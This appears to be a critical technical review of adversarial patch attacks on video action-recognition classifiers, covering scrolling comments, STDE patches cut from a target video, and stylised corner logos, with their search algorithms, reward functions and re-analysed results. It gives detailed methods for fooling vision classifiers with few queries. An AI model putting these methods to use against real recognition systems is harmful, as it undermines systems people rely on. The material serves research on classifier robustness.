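The main experiments tested the classifiers C3D, LRCN and I3D-Slow on two clips per class, 202 from UCF-101 and 102 from HMDB-51. LRCN runs an image classifier on each frame and passes the results to an LSTM. I3D-Slow is the part of a larger network, SlowFast, that processes frames at a low rate. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also placed the comments at random, making as many tries as the learned search had made queries.

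| Dataset and classifier | Learned | Random | Difference in points | Average queries, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 90.1% | 68.8% | 21.3 | 4,273 |
| UCF-101, LRCN | 99.5% | 97.4% | 2.1 | 1,673 |
| UCF-101, I3D-Slow | 96.5% | 89.6% | 6.9 | 1,673 |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 91.2% | 83.3% | 7.9 | 3,122 |
| HMDB-51, LRCN | 99.0% | 93.9% | 5.1 | 980 |
| HMDB-51, I3D-Slow | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 949 |

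Learning where to put the comments helps a great deal on C3D with UCF-101 but very little on LRCN with the same dataset. This would make sense if arrangements that fool the classifier are common for LRCN and rare for C3D. For illustration, if one random arrangement in 500 fools the classifier, 1,673 random tries have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, so learning the placement can add very little. If only one in 10,000 does, 4,273 tries have about a 35% chance, which leaves much more room for improvement.

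The query counts support the same conclusion. If every arrangement in a batch of 500 counts as a query, the average of 949 for I3D-Slow on HMDB-51 is less than two batches. The attack must then have succeeded on many clips in the first batch, which is 500 guesses from an untrained policy network. On C3D with UCF-101, the average is between eight and nine batches, so the policy had time to learn.

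Position thus matters most when the classifier is hard to fool, as it did for photographs in the experiments by Rao, Stutz and Schiele. C3D is also the most accurate of the three classifiers, at 85.88% on UCF-101 against 64.92% for LRCN and 63.39% for I3D-Slow. The less accurate classifiers may have had lower confidence even on clips they labelled correctly, so part of the 99.5% success rate on LRCN may be due to that rather than to the quality of the attack.

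A good score-based search doesn't always beat random placement either. Chen and colleagues replaced the policy network with basin hopping, the method behind the watermark attack on photographs. It reached 65.8% on C3D with UCF-101, three points below random placement, and averaged 10,473 queries. In the other five comparisons, it ranged from one point above random placement to seven points below.

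One query figure looks wrong. Chen and colleagues write that the policy network needed over 22% fewer queries than basin hopping for both C3D and LRCN, on both datasets. But for LRCN on UCF-101, they list 1,673 queries for the policy network and 1,335 for basin hopping. The figure for I3D-Slow is also 1,673, so this one may be a copying error.

The 90.1% success rate on C3D also calls for some caution. In the tuning test, which used the same classifier, dataset and final settings, the attack succeeded on 80.2% of 101 clips. That ten-point difference is larger than the difference between learned and random placement in every row of the table except the top one. A different sample of clips could explain it, as could a different query limit, which Chen and colleagues do not specify. The comparison between learned and random placement is more reliable than either success rate alone, if both were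 tested on the same clips.

Learned arrangements also cover less of the picture than random ones, at 7.5% against 9.0% on C3D with UCF-101 and 5.5% against 8.6% on LRCN. The reward has no term for area, so the difference more likely comes from the final selection, which picks the arrangement that hides the least of the salient region. When the classifier is easy to fool, a batch contains many successful arrangements, which would explain why the difference is larger on LRCN.

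### Comments against a white square

Chen and colleagues tested whether the form of the patch matters by adapting *PatchAttack* to video, with a policy network choosing the position and opacity of one white square. They say the square has the same area as the four comments, but the measured areas differ greatly.

| Dataset and classifier | Fooling rate, comments | Fooling rate, square | Occluded area, comments | Occluded area, square |
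|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 90.1% | 73.3% | 7.5% | 16.9% |
| UCF-101, LRCN | 99.5% | 97.4% | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| UCF-101, I3D-Slow | 96.5% | 92.1% | 5.8% | 14.6% |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 91.2% | 92.2% | 6.4% | 13.5% |
| HMDB-51, LRCN | 99.0% | 96.9% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| HMDB-51, I3D-Slow | 99.0% | 100.0% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

Four comments that don't overlap cover as many pixels as one block of the same total size. The smaller area therefore can't be due to the comments being more scattered, which is the explanation Chen and colleagues give.

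A better explanation is that part of a comment can lie outside the frame. If the starting position u is uniformly distributed from −w to W, the share of a comment inside the first frame averages W/(w + W), which is one half for a comment as wide as the frame. A square matched to the full size of such comments, including the parts outside the frame, would then cover about twice as much of the frame as the comments do. On C3D with UCF-101, random comments cover 9.0%, close to half of the square's 16.9%. This is a reconstruction, since Chen and colleagues do not give the square's dimensions, and it does not explain why the square's area differs between classifiers.

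The mismatch makes the result on C3D with UCF-101 more impressive, because the comments outperform a patch more than twice their visible size by 17 points. On HMDB-51, the square, which has the advantage of a larger area, does one point better against two of the classifiers, a difference of one clip in each case. The comments need fewer queries than the square in three of the six comparisons and more in the other three.

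Chen and colleagues suggest that comments work well because they reach more parts of the scene than a square does. The experiment can't isolate this effect because the comments also differ from the square in shape and texture, and their policy network can adjust twelve values, while the square's can adjust three.

Comments also hide less of the salient region than the square does, but only because they cover less of the picture. On C3D with UCF-101, the salient measure is 2.5% for the comments and 5.7% for the square, about a third of the occluded area in both cases. In all six comparisons, this proportion differs by less than three percentage points between the two kinds of patch.

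The argument that comments can disguise a patch rests mostly on their familiarity. Chen and colleagues show one frame in which a saliency model highlights a white square but not comments of equal area, and they argue that viewers who do notice the comments will find them normal. They report no tests with viewers, and a regular user of a site with scrolling comments might find it odd to see four copies of the same plain description scroll past together.

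### Other classifiers, and attacks without the score

Jiang and colleagues later ran the comment attack with a limit of 10,000 queries. On UCF-101 it succeeded on 70.9% of clips for C3D, 78.2% for the non-local network and 82.1% for TPN. On Kinetics-400 the order reversed, with 90.3% for C3D, 73.7% for the non-local network and 64.9% for TPN, so C3D is not always the hardest classifier to fool. C3D's accuracy was 86.3% on UCF-101 but only 54.3% on Kinetics-400, so the attack again succeeded more often where the classifier was less accurate.

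They also ran a version of the attack that received only the classifier's label. Every arrangement that fails to change the label then earns the same reward, apart from the tiny overlap penalty, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from until an arrangement succeeds. The fooling rate fell by 9 to 17 percentage points in five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, and rose by about 3 in the sixth, TPN on Kinetics-400. The attack still fooled C3D on 59.4% of the UCF-101 clips, which fits the finding that random placement is often enough.

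In this label-only setting, an evolutionary search placed white comments more efficiently than the policy network. It fooled C3D on 65.3% of the UCF-101 clips with an average of 1,229 queries, compared with 4,821 for the original attack, while covering almost the same area. The search could also vary the number of comments, so better placement may not explain all of the gain.

White text is unreliable for targeted attacks. Cao and colleagues blame the small search space, in which only position and opacity can vary. White text also shares the weakness of plain rectangles on photographs. Jiang and colleagues' targeted attacks with white comments reached the chosen label on 17.8% of clips while covering 23.4% of the picture. Filling the comments with pixels from a video of the target class raised the success rate to 23.8% at the same area.

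## Patches cut from another video when only the label is visible

In a side experiment, Jiang and colleagues filled comments with pixels from another video. Their main attack, spatial-temporal differential evolution (STDE), uses plain rectangles instead of comments. Each rectangle shows the matching region of a second video, so a surfing clip might have a moving piece of a billiards clip in the middle of the sea. The attacker needs to see only the label the classifier outputs.

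### A window onto a second video

The second video belongs to the class the attacker wants in a targeted attack, and can belong to any class except the correct one in an untargeted attack. Jiang and colleagues call it the target video in both cases. It replaces δ in the formula for a patched clip, so a patch pixel at row 40, column 60 of the fifth frame has the colour of the same pixel in the same frame of the target video. The attacker doesn't have to search for colours. Moving the patch also changes what it shows, as if someone had cut a hole in the surfing clip and laid it over the billiards clip. A good position hides evidence for the correct label, reveals evidence for another one, or does both.

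Four whole numbers give the row and column of the patch's upper left and lower right corners in each frame, and one bit records whether the patch appears in that frame. A clip of 16 frames needs 64 whole numbers and 16 bits, while choosing every colour freely could require as many as 602,112 values. Even so, a frame of 112 × 112 pixels has about 38.6 million possible rectangles, which gives more than 10^121 arrangements for the clip.

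Some of the same researchers use this encoding for photographs in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023). Their attack, DevoPatch, defines the whole patch with four numbers and fills it with a picture of another class.

### Starting from a patch that already works

STDE and some other label-only attacks begin with an input that already succeeds. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025), for example, starts with a photograph of the target class and moves it toward the original photograph as long as the classifier still gives it the target label.

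STDE's search maintains a population of 15 arrangements, all of which fool the classifier. To create each one, it draws the patch's upper left corner in each frame from the first 40% of the rows and columns, and the lower right corner from the last 40%. Every starting patch therefore covers the centre of the frame, and on average it spans 60% of the frame's height and width. The patch appears in 60% of the frames in an untargeted attack and 70% in a targeted one, so it covers on average about 22% and 25% of the clip, respectively.

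If an arrangement fails, the search draws another. In the pseudocode that Jiang and colleagues published, the rectangles expand to fill the frame after 11 failures and appear in every frame after 12. The thirteenth try is thus the target video itself, apart from at most one row and one column of pixels at the edge. This try is almost certain to succeed, because the experiments use only target videos that the classifier labels correctly.

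STDE has a fooling rate of 100% for every classifier, dataset and goal in the main experiments. This procedure largely guarantees that rate, because filling all 15 places takes at most about 195 queries, far below the limit, and an attack counts as successful even if its patch never shrinks. The rate also stays at 98% or above when a defence processes the frames first, probably for the same reason. The final size of the patch is therefore more informative than the fooling rate.

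### How the search shrinks the patch

The search gives each arrangement a fitness value, and lower values are better:

$$g(x_{adv}) = \begin{cases} \lVert x - x_{adv}\rVert_0 - \lambda I_t & \text{if the attack succeeds} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The classifier's answer only determines which line applies. The first term measures the patch's area, which the attacker can compute without a query. This turns a yes-or-no answer into a value that can improve gradually.

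I_t rewards patches that stay in the same place. For each position that the patch covers in at least two frames, I_t adds the number of those frames. With the published weight of λ = 1, the formula makes sense only if the area term counts a pixel's three colour values separately. If it counted whole pixels, the two terms would cancel wherever patches in different frames overlap, and a patch that never moved could grow without any net penalty.

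If a patch of 10 × 10 pixels appears in two frames, the total is 2 × 300 = 600 when it is in two separate places and 600 − 200 = 400 when it is in the same place in both.

Jiang and colleagues argue that overlapping patches carry more information across time and so help targeted attacks. In their tuning test on C3D, raising λ, the weight on the reward for overlap, from 0 to 1 lowered the average patch area from 21.5% to 20.7% in targeted attacks and left it at 3.58% in untargeted ones. They call the targeted reduction significant, but it is less than one percentage point, and at λ = 2 the patches were larger than with no reward for overlap.

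Each round of the search creates one new arrangement:

1. Take the arrangement with the lowest fitness and two others at random.
2. Combine the three into a new arrangement (mutation).
3. Make small random changes to the result (crossover).
4. Submit the patched clip to the classifier and compute the fitness. If it is lower than the worst fitness in the population, the new arrangement replaces the worst one. Otherwise, discard it.

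Mutation follows two rules, one for the corner coordinates P and one for the frame bits K:

$$P_{new} = P_{best} + \gamma\,(P_i - P_j), \qquad K_{new} = K_{best} \wedge (K_i \vee K_j)$$

The published setting is γ = 1. Suppose that in one frame the patch's upper left corner is at (20, 30) in the best arrangement, and at (25, 40) and (22, 36) in the other two. The new corner is (20, 30) + (25, 40) − (22, 36) = (23, 34). This is three rows below and four columns to the right of the corner in the best arrangement, so the patch is smaller if its lower right corner stays where it is.

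Suppose the bits for a four-frame clip are 1011 in the best arrangement and 0110 and 1100 in the other two. The OR of the last two is 1110, and 1011 AND 1110 is 1010, so the patch disappears from the fourth frame. Because of the AND, mutation can remove the patch from frames of the best arrangement but cannot add it to others.

Differential evolution is named for this use of differences, which also sets the size of the steps automatically. The corners move a long way while the 15 arrangements still vary a lot, and the steps shrink as the arrangements become more alike.

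If all 15 arrangements were identical, every difference between them would be zero and mutation would keep returning the same arrangement. Crossover prevents this by adding −1, 0 or 1 to each coordinate and flipping one frame bit at random, or two in a targeted attack. In the example, the corner might move to (24, 33) and the second bit might flip, which changes 1010 to 1110 and puts the patch back in the second frame. Without crossover, the search stalled early, and Jiang and colleagues report that the targeted area increased by 20%, but they don't specify whether they mean percentage points.

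In most evolutionary algorithms, crossover mixes elements of two parents. Chen, Li and colleagues explain that DevoPatch adds noise instead because the two corners have a fixed order, so the search can't swap individual coordinates freely.

Longer jumps make the video attack, STDE, worse. Raising γ from 1 to 4 increased its average area from 3.89% to 5.83% for untargeted attacks and from 20.7% to 26.2% for targeted ones. In DevoPatch, the same change reduced the untargeted area from 10.0% to 6.9%, though it took five times as many queries. A plausible explanation, which neither group tested, is that a step in STDE moves 16 rectangles at once, while a step in DevoPatch moves only one, so a long jump in STDE is more likely to spoil at least one rectangle.

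Increasing the population from 5 arrangements to 30 reduced the targeted area from 22.0% to 19.8% but raised the average number of queries from 2,640 to 4,850.

### How much of the video the patch has to cover

The main experiments used one clip from each class of UCF-101 and Kinetics-400.

| Dataset and classifier | Area, untargeted | Queries, untargeted | Area, targeted | Queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
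| UCF-101, C3D | 4.06% | 2,600 | 18.7% | 2,700 |
| UCF-101, non-local | 0.70% | 2,620 | 9.33% | 2,820 |
| UCF-101, TPN | 3.64% | 2,730 | 9.41% | 2,850 |
| Kinetics-400, C3D | 2.06% | 1,800 | 26.1% | 8,310 |
| Kinetics-400, non-local | 1.03% | 2,783 | 7.02% | 3,751 |
| Kinetics-400, TPN | 6.14% | 2,798 | 20.0% | 3,677 |

Averaged over the six rows, an untargeted patch covers 2.9% of the video and a targeted one 15.1%, about five times as much. The smallest figure, 0.70%, is equivalent to a square of about 19 × 19 pixels in every frame if the non-local network receives 224 × 224 frames. The settings for a competing attack imply that it does. The largest figure, 26.1%, is about the area of a square half as wide and half as high as the frame.

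C3D on Kinetics-400, the least accurate classifier in the table, needs the largest targeted patches but only small untargeted ones. If a classifier barely recognises the original action, a small patch may be enough to change the label, but it may take a large part of the target video for the classifier to recognise the other action. C3D's average targeted patch is slightly larger than the 25% that a random starting arrangement covers, so many of these clips must have needed much larger patches at the start, and some of those patches stayed large.

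On both datasets, untargeted attacks succeed with smaller patches against the non-local network than against the other two classifiers. This fits the idea that a patch can directly affect every position in such a network, but other differences could also explain the result. The non-local network is the least accurate of the three on UCF-101, and on Kinetics-400 it receives 32 frames while the others receive 16.

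STDE's advantage over other attacks is harder to judge than its 100% success rate suggests. Jiang and colleagues ran several competing attacks in the same label-only setting, with patches covering roughly the same area as STDE's do on average. The texture attack from *PatchAttack*, using the target video instead of its texture dictionary, made C3D output the target label on 82.1% of UCF-101 clips with patches covering 25% of the video. But that attack had to use the same area on every clip, whereas STDE can use 5% on an easy clip and 60% on a hard one. A fairer comparison would count the clips on which STDE succeeds with patches covering no more than 25% of the video, but the published tables contain only averages.

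STDE's query counts don't show how many queries it needs to fool the classifier, because it does so before it starts shrinking the patch. The counts probably include all queries until the patch reaches its smallest size, as DevoPatch's do, although Jiang and colleagues define them only as an average over all videos. For a competing attack with a fixed patch area, the count instead reflects how many queries it takes to find a patch that works.

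The query counts seem to be reproducible. In *LocalStyleFool*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2024) reran STDE on C3D with UCF-101 and needed an average of 2,820 queries for untargeted attacks and 2,910 for targeted ones. They don't report the patch area.

### Selected frames or every frame

Earlier attacks on video also changed only some of the frames. One method masks the frames one at a time and uses the change in the classifier's score to decide which matter. This takes many queries, an objection that *TenAd* (2025) also makes to attacks based on key frames. A label-only attacker also has no score to rank the frames by. STDE instead evolves the frame bits along with the rectangles. If the patch still works after it is removed from a frame, its area is smaller, so the search is likely to keep the change.

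To measure the effect of selecting frames, Jiang and colleagues ran a version of the attack that patches every frame and evolves only the rectangles. In the targeted attack on C3D with UCF-101, this version's patches covered 24.9% of the video, against 18.7% for the full attack. Selecting frames reduced the patched area in 11 of the 12 combinations of classifier, dataset and goal. The exception was the untargeted attack on TPN with UCF-101, where the area rose from 3.47% to 3.64%.

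The area fell most for the non-local network on Kinetics-400, from 18.4% to 7.02% in targeted attacks and from 2.71% to 1.03% in untargeted attacks. This classifier takes 32 frames, so the attack may be able to leave more frames unchanged.

The average area can shrink even if the patch that viewers see stays the same size. If the C3D attack leaves the patch in 12 of 16 frames, an average of 18.7% means that it covers 24.9% of each of those frames, the same share as in the version that patches every frame. The whole reduction could come from the frames without a patch. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many frames still have a patch at the end of the search.

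The share of frames patched at the start of the search has little effect on the final patched area. When the search started with 40% to 100% of frames patched, the area was 3.8% to 4.1% in untargeted attacks and 20.7% to 21.7% in targeted attacks. Even a search that starts with every frame patched can remove the patch from frames where it isn't needed.

### What the second video contributes

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the target video with random noise or blocks of plain colour. Untargeted attacks still worked, but the patches covered about 5% more area. The 5% appears to mean percentage points, which would more than double the patch area on C3D.

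Targeted attacks with noise patches failed before the search began. The classifier doesn't label even a frame full of noise as the target class, such as billiards, so enlarging the patch never produces a successful arrangement that the search can then shrink. Targeted attacks are therefore guaranteed to succeed because their patches are cut from the target video.

Against C3D on UCF-101, the random search from *Sparse-RS*, which builds its patch from coloured squares, reached the target label on 4.0% of clips. The texture attack, which filled the same 25% of the picture with the target video, reached it on 82.1%. The two attacks also search differently, so patch content may not explain the whole gap. But when Yang and colleagues varied the search and the texture separately in their experiments on photographs, texture accounted for nearly all the difference.

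The results for comments are more mixed. Filling white comments with the target video helped slightly in targeted attacks, but in untargeted ones it lowered the success rate from 65.3% to 60.4% and raised the average number of queries from 1,229 to 1,773. Each difference in success is five or six clips out of 101. White comments therefore work at least as well as video-filled ones in untargeted attacks.

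Comments filled with the target video usually failed at targeted attacks, even though they covered 23.4% of the picture, while rectangles covered an average of 18.7% and succeeded every time. One likely reason is that a rectangle shows a continuous piece of the other scene, while the comments show only scattered fragments. Another is that a rectangle can grow until it fills the frame, which the comments can't do. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

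The choice of target video matters less. When Jiang and colleagues took ten target videos from YouTube instead of UCF-101, the average targeted area for C3D stayed almost the same, at 19.0%. It fell from 9.33% to 5.32% for the non-local network and from 9.41% to 6.80% for TPN. They also attacked the same 50 clips with five different target videos in turn, and the choice had almost no effect on untargeted attacks and a slight effect on targeted ones.

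Heatmaps can show which regions of a video contribute most to the classifier's decision. In examples of targeted attacks, these regions moved from the action in the original video to the patch, even when the patch was missing from some frames. The classifier seems to recognise the action inside the patch and give it more weight than the rest of the picture.

The experiments don't show whether the attack depends on the movement in the target video. A patch that repeated one still frame of that video would test this and would also flicker less.

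### Whether a patch that comes and goes is harder to notice

Jiang and colleagues report three scores that compare the attacked clip with the original, to support their view that sparse patches are hard to notice. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between pixel values. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts this error on a logarithmic scale where higher values mean a closer match. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

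| Attack on C3D | SSIM | PSNR | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling comments | 0.864 | 22.74 | 430.3 |
| STDE | 0.978 | 34.04 | 120.2 |

STDE does better on all three, but the scores appear to describe only its untargeted attacks, because the figures in the same comparison for how much of the salient region each attack covers match the untargeted results on UCF-101. Targeted patches on C3D cover more than four times as much of the video, so they would presumably score much worse.

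The scores also suggest that STDE's patches vary widely in size, with some probably tiny and others far larger than average. For ordinary 8-bit colours, PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), so an MSE of 120.2 corresponds to a PSNR of 27.3, well below the 34.04 in the table. Both can be correct if they are averages over clips with very different errors, because clips with almost no change raise the average PSNR. For comments, the same calculation gives 21.8, within one point of the reported 22.74.

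None of the three scores measures flicker. *FeatureFool* (2025) describes SSIM for video as a comparison of each frame with its clean counterpart, averaged over time. A frame without a patch scores a perfect 1. If a patch lowers a frame's score to 0.90, a 16-frame clip scores 0.90 with the patch in every frame and 0.975 with it in only four. The score is the same whether those four frames are consecutive or scattered through the clip, although the patch would flash on and off if they were scattered.

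Flashing tends to attract the eye. People quickly and accurately detect objects that suddenly appear or disappear, according to research reviewed in *Behavioural and electrophysiological modulations of onset primacy in visual change detection*. Sudden appearances also tend to capture attention, although *The dual impact of irrelevant visual onsets* explains that researchers still disagree about how automatic this is. To limit visible flicker, the attack in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) penalises differences between its alterations to consecutive frames.

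The speed of the flicker should also affect how visible the patch is. Human vision is generally more sensitive to slow changes in contrast, and this sensitivity starts to fall at around 8 to 10 cycles per second, according to *The temporal frequency tuning of continuous flash suppression*. At 25 frames per second, a patch in every other frame flickers 12.5 times per second, and one that alternates between four frames on and four off flickers about three times per second. The faster pattern might be somewhat less visible, but the sensitivity figures come from tests with simple striped patterns, and an opaque piece of another video is much more conspicuous. STDE's fitness function has no term for flicker speed.

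A patch can also flicker without disappearing, since each frame has its own rectangle. The reward for overlap makes jumps between frames less likely but doesn't rule them out.

STDE's search also doesn't keep patches out of the part of the frame where viewers are likely to look. In the label-only test on C3D with UCF-101, about 40% of the area of its untargeted patches lies in this salient region, compared with about 37% for the scrolling comments.

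Jiang and colleagues did not test their patches on viewers, but Cao, Li and colleagues later did. Their own attack, LocalStyleFool, changes the colours and textures of whole regions instead of inserting a patch, and they surveyed people online to compare it with STDE and other videos. They received 97 valid responses, with ratings from 1 to 5:

| Videos | Naturalness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
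| STDE | 2.32 | 1.91 |
| LocalStyleFool | 3.45 | 3.65 |
| Unaltered | 3.60 | 3.92 |

When viewers compared an STDE video with a LocalStyleFool video, 6.2% judged only the STDE video to be real and 10.3% judged both to be real. The other 83.5% did not judge the STDE video to be real.

Cao, Li and colleagues, who collected these ratings, have a competing attack, and they don't specify whether the STDE videos came from targeted or untargeted attacks. Still, the gap between STDE and unaltered video is too large to dismiss, and it is wider for consistency than for naturalness. They attribute this to conspicuous patches that appear in only a few frames. But they define consistency as smoothness between neighbouring pixels as well as between frames, so a hard-edged patch would lower the score even if it never flickered. Showing viewers the version of STDE that patches every frame would help separate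 these effects, but the survey did not include it.

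## Stylised logos placed near the corners

Viewers are used to seeing a small logo in the corner of a video, and a logo that stays in place doesn't flash on and off as an intermittent patch does. LogoStyleFool, a score-based attack by Cao and colleagues, relies on this by inserting a single logo at the same position in every frame. It first builds a few small images that push the classifier toward a label, then searches for the best combination of logo, colouring, size and position, and finally adjusts the pixels inside the logo.

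Some of the same researchers had earlier changed the colours and textures of entire videos, which could turn skin green or leaves blue. Confining the change to a logo leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

### Building the style images

A style image supplies the colours and texture that the attack later transfers to a logo. It starts as a small image of random colours. The attack enlarges it to the video's dimensions, submits it to the classifier, and keeps changing it to raise the probability of the target label or, in an untargeted attack, to lower the probability of the correct label.

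The changes follow SimBA, a method for photographs that Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced. In its simplest form, SimBA works like this:

1. Pick a random pixel and colour channel that the search has not used yet.
2. Add a fixed amount to that value and query the classifier.
3. Keep the change if the classifier's score moves in the right direction.
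4. Otherwise, subtract the same amount and query again. If that doesn't help either, leave the value as it was.

On photographs, the search takes only 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, because it skips the subtraction whenever the addition works. Cao and colleagues do not limit how far the style image may change, because it never appears in the video.

They build five style images per clip, each from a different random start. In a tuning test on 20 clips from UCF-101, this took an average of 2,487 queries for targeted attacks and 1.1 for untargeted ones. The 1.1 must be a count per image, because testing five images takes at least five queries. The untargeted count is so low because the classifier almost never labels a frame full of random colours as a given action, such as surfing. The style images in an untargeted attack are therefore little more than random colours.

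### Transferring the style to a logo

Cao and colleagues take their logos from LLD, a dataset of more than 600,000 logos from the web, introduced in *Logo Synthesis and Manipulation with Clustered Generative Adversarial Networks*. They discard logos with transparent pixels or large white areas, which can pick up odd colours during style transfer, and choose 100 of the rest at random.

Style transfer then looks for a new image, l_s, that keeps the shapes of the logo l but has the colours and texture of the style image x_v. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

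$$l_s^* = \arg\min_{l_s}\; \lambda_c L_{cont}(l, l_s) + \lambda_s L_{sty}(l_s, x_v) + \lambda_{tv} L_{tv}(l_s)$$

For details of the losses, Cao and colleagues refer to *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (2016). Both main losses use the features that a separate image network computes. If F_j(l) denotes the features of l at layer j, with C_j channels of H_j × W_j values each, the content loss is

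$$L_{cont} = \frac{1}{C_j H_j W_j}\,\lVert F_j(l_s) - F_j(l)\rVert_2^2$$

This loss compares features position by position, so it is small only if the new logo has similar shapes in the same places. The style loss compares Gram matrices, the same summaries that Yang and colleagues used for their texture dictionary:

$$L_{sty} = \sum_j \lVert G_j(l_s) - G_j(x_v)\rVert_F^2$$

The Gram matrices don't record where features occur, so if the style image has orange stripes, orange stripes anywhere in the logo lower the loss. Their size doesn't depend on the dimensions of either image, so the style image can be smaller or larger than the logo. The third loss, L_tv, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which reduces speckle.

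The attacker runs the style transfer on their own computer, without querying the classifier. Cao and colleagues noticed that logos with letters usually looked more natural after the transfer, perhaps because letters have simple outlines and a single colour. An early version of their paper also reported that such logos misled classifiers more often, but it gave no figures, and the later version omits the claim.

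The style image may lose much of its effect in the transfer. The classifier gave it the target label when it filled the whole frame, but the logo covers only about 5% of the frame. The transfer also preserves features measured by a different network, which may not be the ones the video classifier responded to.

### Counting the arrangements

The attack next chooses a logo, a style image, the logo's scale, and the row and column of the logo's upper left corner. The scale is 0.75, 0.8125, 0.875, 0.9375 or 1, so a 32 × 32 logo can have sides of 24, 26, 28, 30 or 32 pixels.

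In a 112 × 112 frame, a logo with sides of s pixels has (113 − s)² possible positions. This gives 7,921 positions for the smallest size, 6,561 for the largest, and 36,165 across all five sizes. With 100 logos and 5 style images, there are 36,165 × 500, or about 18 million, combinations.

The 18 million arrangements are far fewer than the roughly 7 × 10²⁵ settings for four scrolling comments, although comments can't change their colour or texture. A policy network searches the arrangements with the same policy-gradient update as in the comment attack, trying 50 per round in targeted attacks and 30 in untargeted ones. In the tuning tests, the search with five style images used about 1,700 queries per targeted attack, enough to try about one arrangement in 10,000.

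### What it costs to leave the corner

The reward for an arrangement depends on the classifier's score, the logo's area and its distance from the corner:

$$R = \ln p_t - 0.004\,A - 0.2\,d \quad\text{(targeted)}, \qquad R = \ln(1 - p_y) - 0.004\,A - 0.2\,d \quad\text{(untargeted)}$$

Here p_t and p_y are the probabilities of the target and correct labels, and A is the logo's area in pixels. The distance d is the shortest of the four distances between a corner of the logo and the matching corner of the frame.

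A full-size logo covers 1,024 pixels and loses 4.1 units of reward for its area, while a 24 × 24 logo covers 576 pixels and loses 2.3, a difference of 1.79. Because the reward uses the logarithm of the probability, two logos at the same distance from a corner get equal rewards only if the target label is e^1.79 ≈ 6 times as probable with the larger one. If the target's probability with the small logo is above one sixth, the larger logo can't match its reward, since no probability exceeds 1.

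Distance from the nearest corner reduces the reward far more. A full-size logo in the centre of the frame starts at row 40 and column 40, so it lies 40√2 ≈ 57 pixels from the nearest corner and loses 11.3 units of reward. To match the reward of the same logo in the corner, it would have to make the target label about 82,000 times as likely.

The table compares other placements with a 24 × 24 logo exactly in the corner. The last column gives the factor by which each placement would have to raise the target's probability to get the same reward as the corner logo.

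| Logo | Position | Total penalty | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | Corner | 2.3 | 1 |
| 32 × 32 | Corner | 4.1 | 6 |
| 24 × 24 | Middle of an edge | 11.1 | 6,600 |
| 32 × 32 | Middle of an edge | 12.1 | 18,000 |
| 24 × 24 | Centre | 14.7 | 254,000 |
| 32 × 32 | Centre | 15.4 | 492,000 |

The logo can be placed in the centre, but the reward makes this very unlikely. If a full-size logo in the corner gives the target label a probability above 0.0000122, the same logo in the centre can't get a higher reward, even with a probability of 1. In an untargeted attack, the logo can get a higher reward in the centre only if the classifier remains more than 99.998% confident in the correct label when the logo is in the corner.

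The penalty is almost as high in the middle of an edge, even though a logo there may hide as little of the action as one in a corner. So the penalty reflects where viewers expect logos more than what the logo covers.

A small move away from the corner needs only a modest rise in probability to offset the distance penalty. One extra pixel requires a probability 22% higher, while ten require one 7.4 times as high. On average, the final logos lay 13.6 pixels from the corner in targeted attacks and 11.7 in untargeted ones, roughly the distance of a logo about ten pixels from both edges of the frame. The policy network may have found positions where the higher probability outweighed the penalty, or its search may have ended before the logo reached the corner.

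### Pixel changes inside the logo

The policy network can only combine ready-made parts. The last stage, LogoS-DCT, changes the pixels of the chosen logo separately in each frame, so it can adjust 27,648 colour values for the smallest logo and 49,152 for the largest.

It adapts a version of SimBA that adds and subtracts wave patterns instead of changing single pixels. The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents any image as a sum of cosine waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Guo and colleagues found that broad patterns usually lower a classifier's confidence faster than single-pixel changes. For 98% of the wave patterns they sampled, either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the probability of the correct label, compared with 73% of the single-pixel changes.

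Cao and colleagues pick a wave at random, multiply it by a step size of 0.2, cut away everything outside the logo and test whether the result raises the target's probability. SimBA uses each wave only once, but a single pass was rarely enough for a targeted attack on video, so LogoS-DCT goes through the waves repeatedly. A later pass can reverse or cancel a wave but can't make it stronger, because each wave's contribution must remain −0.2, 0 or +0.2.

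The published pseudocode tests each wave with all three values, including zero. If the program does the same, it makes three queries per wave, about twice as many as SimBA.

The attack has two versions. One clips the changes so that no colour value moves by more than 0.1, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other leaves them unclipped.

### Why targeted attacks need the pixel changes

The table gives fooling rates for the clipped version before and after the pixel changes, on 100 clips per dataset. The query counts are averages for the complete attack.

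| Dataset and classifier | Targeted, before | Targeted, after | Queries | Untargeted, before | Untargeted, after | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 9% | 49% | 26,382 | 81% | 97% | 3,309 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 6% | 42% | 22,856 | 85% | 97% | 2,279 |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 14% | 63% | 19,254 | 90% | 98% | 2,690 |
| HMDB-51, I3D | 18% | 69% | 19,584 | 96% | 100% | 926 |

Most untargeted attacks succeed without any pixel changes, after an average of 680 to 997 queries. Most targeted attacks fail without pixel changes, because the target label has to score higher than every other label.

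Because the reward uses the logarithm of the target label's probability, it can rise a lot while that probability stays low. If the best arrangement raises the target's probability from 0.000001 to 0.001, the reward rises by 6.9, but "surfing" may still have a probability of 0.9. When Cao and colleagues ran the comment attack with a target label, the reward levelled off while the target's probability was usually still below 0.01. Larger batches increased the number of queries without raising the fooling rate much. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning may not find a successful arrangement even in a large search space.

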